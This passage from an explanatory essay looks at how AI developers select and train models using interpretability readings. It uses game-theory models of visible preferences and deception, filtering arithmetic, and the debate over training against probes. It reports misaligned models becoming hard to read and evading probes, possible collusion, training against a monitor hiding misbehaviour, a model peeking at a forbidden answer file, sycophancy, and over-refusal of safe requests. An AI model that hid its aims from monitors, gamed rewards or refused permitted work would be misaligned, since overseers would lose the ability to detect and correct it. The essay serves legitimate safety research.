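If people trust only those with the sign, a cooperator expects 1.6 and a defector 0.9, so cooperators spread. Once they make up more than 78% of the population, even a stranger without the sign is probably a cooperator. People then trust everyone, and defectors spread because they earn 3 while cooperators earn 2. The population settles at 78% cooperators, where people trust a stranger without the sign about 41% of the time and both types earn the same. Defectors survive because people ignore the sign when cooperators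 are common enough, just as the developer with a prior of 0.995 ignored flags.

A more reliable sign supports more cooperators. If 95% of them carried it and only 5% of defectors did, the population would settle at 95% cooperators. But if defectors could copy the sign 60% of the time, their expected payoff would be 1.8 even if people trusted only those who carried it, compared with 1.6 for cooperators. The share of cooperators would then fall until nobody trusted anyone. In this example, the sign protects cooperators only if it is more than 1.5 times as common among them as among defectors, because a defector gains 1.5 times as much as a cooperator from being trusted.

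### Seeing preferences some of the time

*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) allows for any preferences, not just a taste for honesty. In its model, members of a large population meet in random pairs to play a game. Each acts on its own preferences, but the game's actual payoffs determine which preferences spread. A player observes its partner's preferences with probability *p*, and otherwise knows only how common each kind of preference is. An outcome is stable if a small group of newcomers with other preferences can't do better than the existing population.

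If players always observe each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other way of playing would earn them all more. If they never do, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium, and every strict equilibrium (one in which anyone who deviates alone does worse) is stable.

The Prisoner's Dilemma illustrates the difference. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner 0. A few newcomers enter a population of defectors and cooperate only when they recognise one another. Against the defectors, they defect and earn 1. If preferences are always visible, the newcomers earn 3 among themselves, so they spread and mutual defection is unstable. They have no advantage if preferences are never visible, because they can't recognise one another.

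Dekel and colleagues showed that, for outcomes in which nobody randomises, these conclusions mostly hold under small changes in *p*, but an inefficient strict equilibrium may be unstable for any *p* above zero. For example, suppose each newcomer independently recognises another 10% of the time. When only one of a pair recognises the other, they earn 0 and 5, an average of 2.5. Newcomers average 1.29 across all their meetings with one another, which is still more than 1, so they spread.

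This depends on the observations being rare but perfectly accurate. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, replaced them with an almost uninformative signal and found that every strict equilibrium is then stable, no matter how often the signal arrives. In the example, a newcomer who mistakes a defector for another newcomer cooperates and gets 0 instead of 1. While newcomers are rare, nearly everyone they meet is a defector, so even a few such mistakes cancel the gain. Interpretability readings are sometimes wrong, so Pardo's result may describe them better than the exception does.

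"Efficient" here means good for the players, so selection among AI models that can read one another could favour collusion.

In *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, Heller and Mohlin (2017) let individuals become better at hiding their preferences, which Dekel and colleagues' model does not allow. Each individual has preferences and a level of cognitive sophistication, and higher levels subtract more from its payoff. In some meetings, the more sophisticated player deceives the other about its own preferences and intentions. In the rest, both players see each other's preferences.

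Essentially only efficient outcomes can be stable in this model too. Under further mild assumptions, an efficient outcome is stable if and only if the gain from deviating is smaller than the effective cost of deception, which is roughly the cost of the extra sophistication per successful deception. Suppose the extra sophistication costs 0.1 and deceives a partner 50% of the time. The effective cost is then 0.2, so a deviation that gains 0.3 would undermine cooperation. If better inspection cut the success rate to 20%, the effective cost would rise to 0.5 and cooperation could last.

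Heller and Mohlin also found that everyone has the same ability to deceive in stable states where nobody randomises, but that skilled and unskilled deceivers can coexist in other stable states. So a developer that finds several models easy to read can't assume that the rest are too.

### Filtering candidates by a reading

A developer can select more directly than evolution does, by reading each candidate model and discarding those flagged as misaligned. Suppose that 80 of 100 models are aligned, and each round of reading flags 5% of them. Another 15 are misaligned and easy to read, and each round flags 90% of them. The last 5 are also misaligned, but each round flags only 5% of them, the same rate as for aligned models. The table gives the average number of each kind that remain, assuming that errors are independent between rounds.

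| Rounds of filtering | Aligned | Misaligned, easy to read | Misaligned, hard to read | Misaligned share of all models | Hard-to-read share of misaligned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 15 | 5 | 20% | 25% |
| 1 | 76 | 1.5 | 4.75 | 7.6% | 76% |
| 2 | 72.2 | 0.15 | 4.51 | 6.1% | 97% |
| 3 | 68.6 | 0.02 | 4.29 | 5.9% | 99.7% |

The first round of filtering lowers the misaligned share a lot, and later rounds lower it very little. Every round removes the same fraction of aligned models as of hard-to-read misaligned ones, so there are always 16 aligned models for each hard-to-read misaligned one. Further filtering therefore can't bring the misaligned share below 1 in 17, or about 5.9%, but it keeps discarding aligned models. The third round discards about 3.6 aligned models while removing 0.14 easy-to-read misaligned ones.

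The tool's detection rate for the misaligned models that remain drops from 69% at the start to 25% after one round and 8% after two, even though no model in this example tries to hide anything. A clean third reading therefore raises the odds of alignment by only about 3%, but a developer who still relied on the original 69% would think it triples them.

Real models won't divide neatly into two kinds, but if some misaligned models are harder to read than others, they will pass the filter more often. Haralambiev's "Fanatic", which the probe flagged about as often as a harmless model, would pass easily. If the next models inherit traits from those that pass, for example because a developer trains them on those models' outputs, the tool may have a low detection rate for the whole next generation from the start.

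### Whether to train on readings

A developer could also train flagged models until the flags stop, instead of discarding them. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz called this "the most forbidden technique" in 2025, and *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals* (Nanda, 2026) describes that view as common among people working on the safety of advanced AI.

Its supporters point out that a model trained on its conduct can produce the right outputs for the wrong reasons. Nanda suggests that using internals may make it easier to specify some of what developers want, such as that a model acts for the right reasons and not just because it knows someone is watching. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) proposes observing what a model would learn from each piece of data and letting it learn only what is intended.

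The best evidence for this comes from *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied open models trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. During this training, the models learned to drop their own answers when a user objected. The data hardly showed the problem. An AI judge found fewer than 1% of the training answers sycophantic, and more of those were on the rejected side. Removing suspicious examples barely helped. The researchers then penalised the model for relying on its internal representation of sycophancy when it ranked the answers. With this penalty, sycophancy stayed near its level before training, and the models kept the improvement in ability that the training was meant to provide.

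In another experiment, they trained a model on number puzzles and told it not to open a file containing the answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the rate of peeking from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. With a penalty based on an internal score, the model nearly stopped peeking and solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles honestly. Excluding runs with peeking from training, a method that relies on conduct alone, worked in only one of three attempts. The internal penalty's effect carried over to chess puzzles, which the model had not trained on.

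Opponents of such training want to keep interpretability as a test set, an independent check that training has never influenced, though they don't deny that training on internals can improve behaviour. In the discussion under Nanda's post, one commenter argued that if developers train against a model's internals and the bad behaviour disappears, the internals may simply have stopped revealing it. A developer who has trained only on conduct can still look for the cause in the written reasoning and then in the activations, but once the activations are part of training too, there may be no earlier stage left to check.

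There is a precedent in written reasoning: *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) recounts that Baker and colleagues showed in 2025 that training against a monitor of a model's reasoning can leave the misbehaviour in place while making it harder to see in the reasoning. The same commenter worried about the burden of proof, because AI companies tend to use a method that works unless someone has already shown that it damages monitoring.

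Nanda replies that all training optimises some imperfect measure of what developers want, and that only experiments can show whether internals are a worse choice than behaviour. Interpretability also includes several tools, so a probe might fail while others keep working. Nanda doesn't yet trust any lie detector enough to treat interpretability as an established test.

The experiments so far show some damage, most of it reversible. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained models to be less harmful or more honest using only probe scores. When the probes stayed fixed, the scores improved but much of the harmful behaviour remained. When the researchers kept updating the probes, behaviour improved as well, and new probes could still detect harmfulness and dishonesty. When asked how to make a bomb, one of the improved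 models explained how to cook chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". That answer is harmless, but we can't tell from it whether the model's aims changed.

When Fel and colleagues repeated the harmfulness experiment, the original probe's AUROC fell from 87% to 64% in one model and 52% in another. When they used internal scores only as a reward for the text the model wrote, the original probe kept an AUROC of 84% to 85%, and harmful answers became even rarer. However, these models also refused 14% to 20% of safe requests, and with much longer training their answers turned into moralising or repeated refusals. In Wehner and Fritz's *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), whether the original probe kept working also depended on the training method, and retrained probes regained high accuracy.

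The good results with retrained probes are less reassuring for hidden aims than for harmful text. Retraining a probe requires labelled examples, and although anyone can label an answer as harmful by reading it, a model's hidden aim can't be labelled that way. A probe for harmful text also detects a passing state rather than a type. Fel and colleagues leave open whether their results hold for the largest models and training runs.

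Supporters also disagree about updating the probes. Libon and colleagues found it essential. Nanda concedes that repeated updates probably make the training more effective, but expects them to put more pressure on the model to become unreadable and eventually to defeat probing. If both are right, developers would be most tempted to use the version of the training that most damages their ability to read the model.

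The filtering example shows what the dispute turns on. Suppose training continues until the probe flags the 15 easy-to-read misaligned models no more often than aligned ones. In a share *r* of them, the training has replaced the misaligned aims with aligned ones. The others keep their aims and have become hard to read. The number of misaligned models out of 100 is then

$$5 + 15(1-r).$$

If *r* is 1, only 5 misaligned models remain, a smaller share than any amount of filtering would leave. If *r* is 0, all 20 remain and all are hard to read. Training leaves a smaller misaligned share than two rounds of filtering only if *r* is above about 0.93. The probe can't be used to tell which case has occurred, because it flags 5% of the models whatever *r* is.

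It is also unclear how soon AI companies might adopt the method. Nanda thinks that adding internals to the training of frontier models would be too much trouble unless the benefits were large, but a commenter estimated that the engineering would take a few days. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership.

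### Keeping some readings in reserve

Goodfire suggests a compromise in which developers train with one set of interpretability techniques and test with another. Suppose a developer has a second tool that flags 5% of aligned models and half of misaligned ones, whether or not the first tool can read them. After the developer trains against the first tool, the second would flag about 7% of the 100 models if the training had corrected every aim it could reach, and 14% if it had only made the models harder to read. The second tool therefore provides evidence about *r* that the first can't.

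A developer who keeps the second tool for testing gives up a useful filter. After two rounds with the first tool, 6.1% of the remaining models are misaligned. One round with the second would reduce this to 3.3%, while a third round with the first would barely change it. The developer therefore accepts almost twice the rate of misaligned models in exchange for a better estimate of that rate. The estimate may still be imprecise, because telling a 7% flag rate from a 14% one with much confidence takes roughly a hundred models, and a developer may train only a few at the frontier.

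The reserved tool also has to differ enough from the one used in training. Probes in different models make correlated errors, which suggests that a second probe trained on the same examples may miss the same things as the first. Nanda doesn't know whether training against a probe would also damage other kinds of tools, such as those that give written answers to questions about activations. Developers could test this on model organisms before relying on the reserved tool, but they would have to repeat the test as their training methods changed.

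A reading that is kept out of the training signal can still affect which model is selected. Suppose a developer uses the tool from the filtering example only to audit finished models, but starts again with a new model whenever the tool flags one. The first model to pass has a 7.6% chance of being misaligned, the same as after one round of filtering, and if it is misaligned, there is a 76% chance that it is the hard-to-read kind. Starting again has made the model safer on average, but because the developer has now used the tool as a filter, a second clean reading from it would be much weaker evidence than the first. Fel and colleagues mention that a similar indirect pressure already arises when developers adjust rewards or other training settings after seeing a model cheat.

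A developer could avoid some of this by investigating the cause of a flag before training a replacement. If the developer finds a fault in the data or the rewards, they can correct it without using the reading to choose among models. But investigations take time and may not reveal a cause, and a developer who never acts on a reserved reading gets no protection from it.
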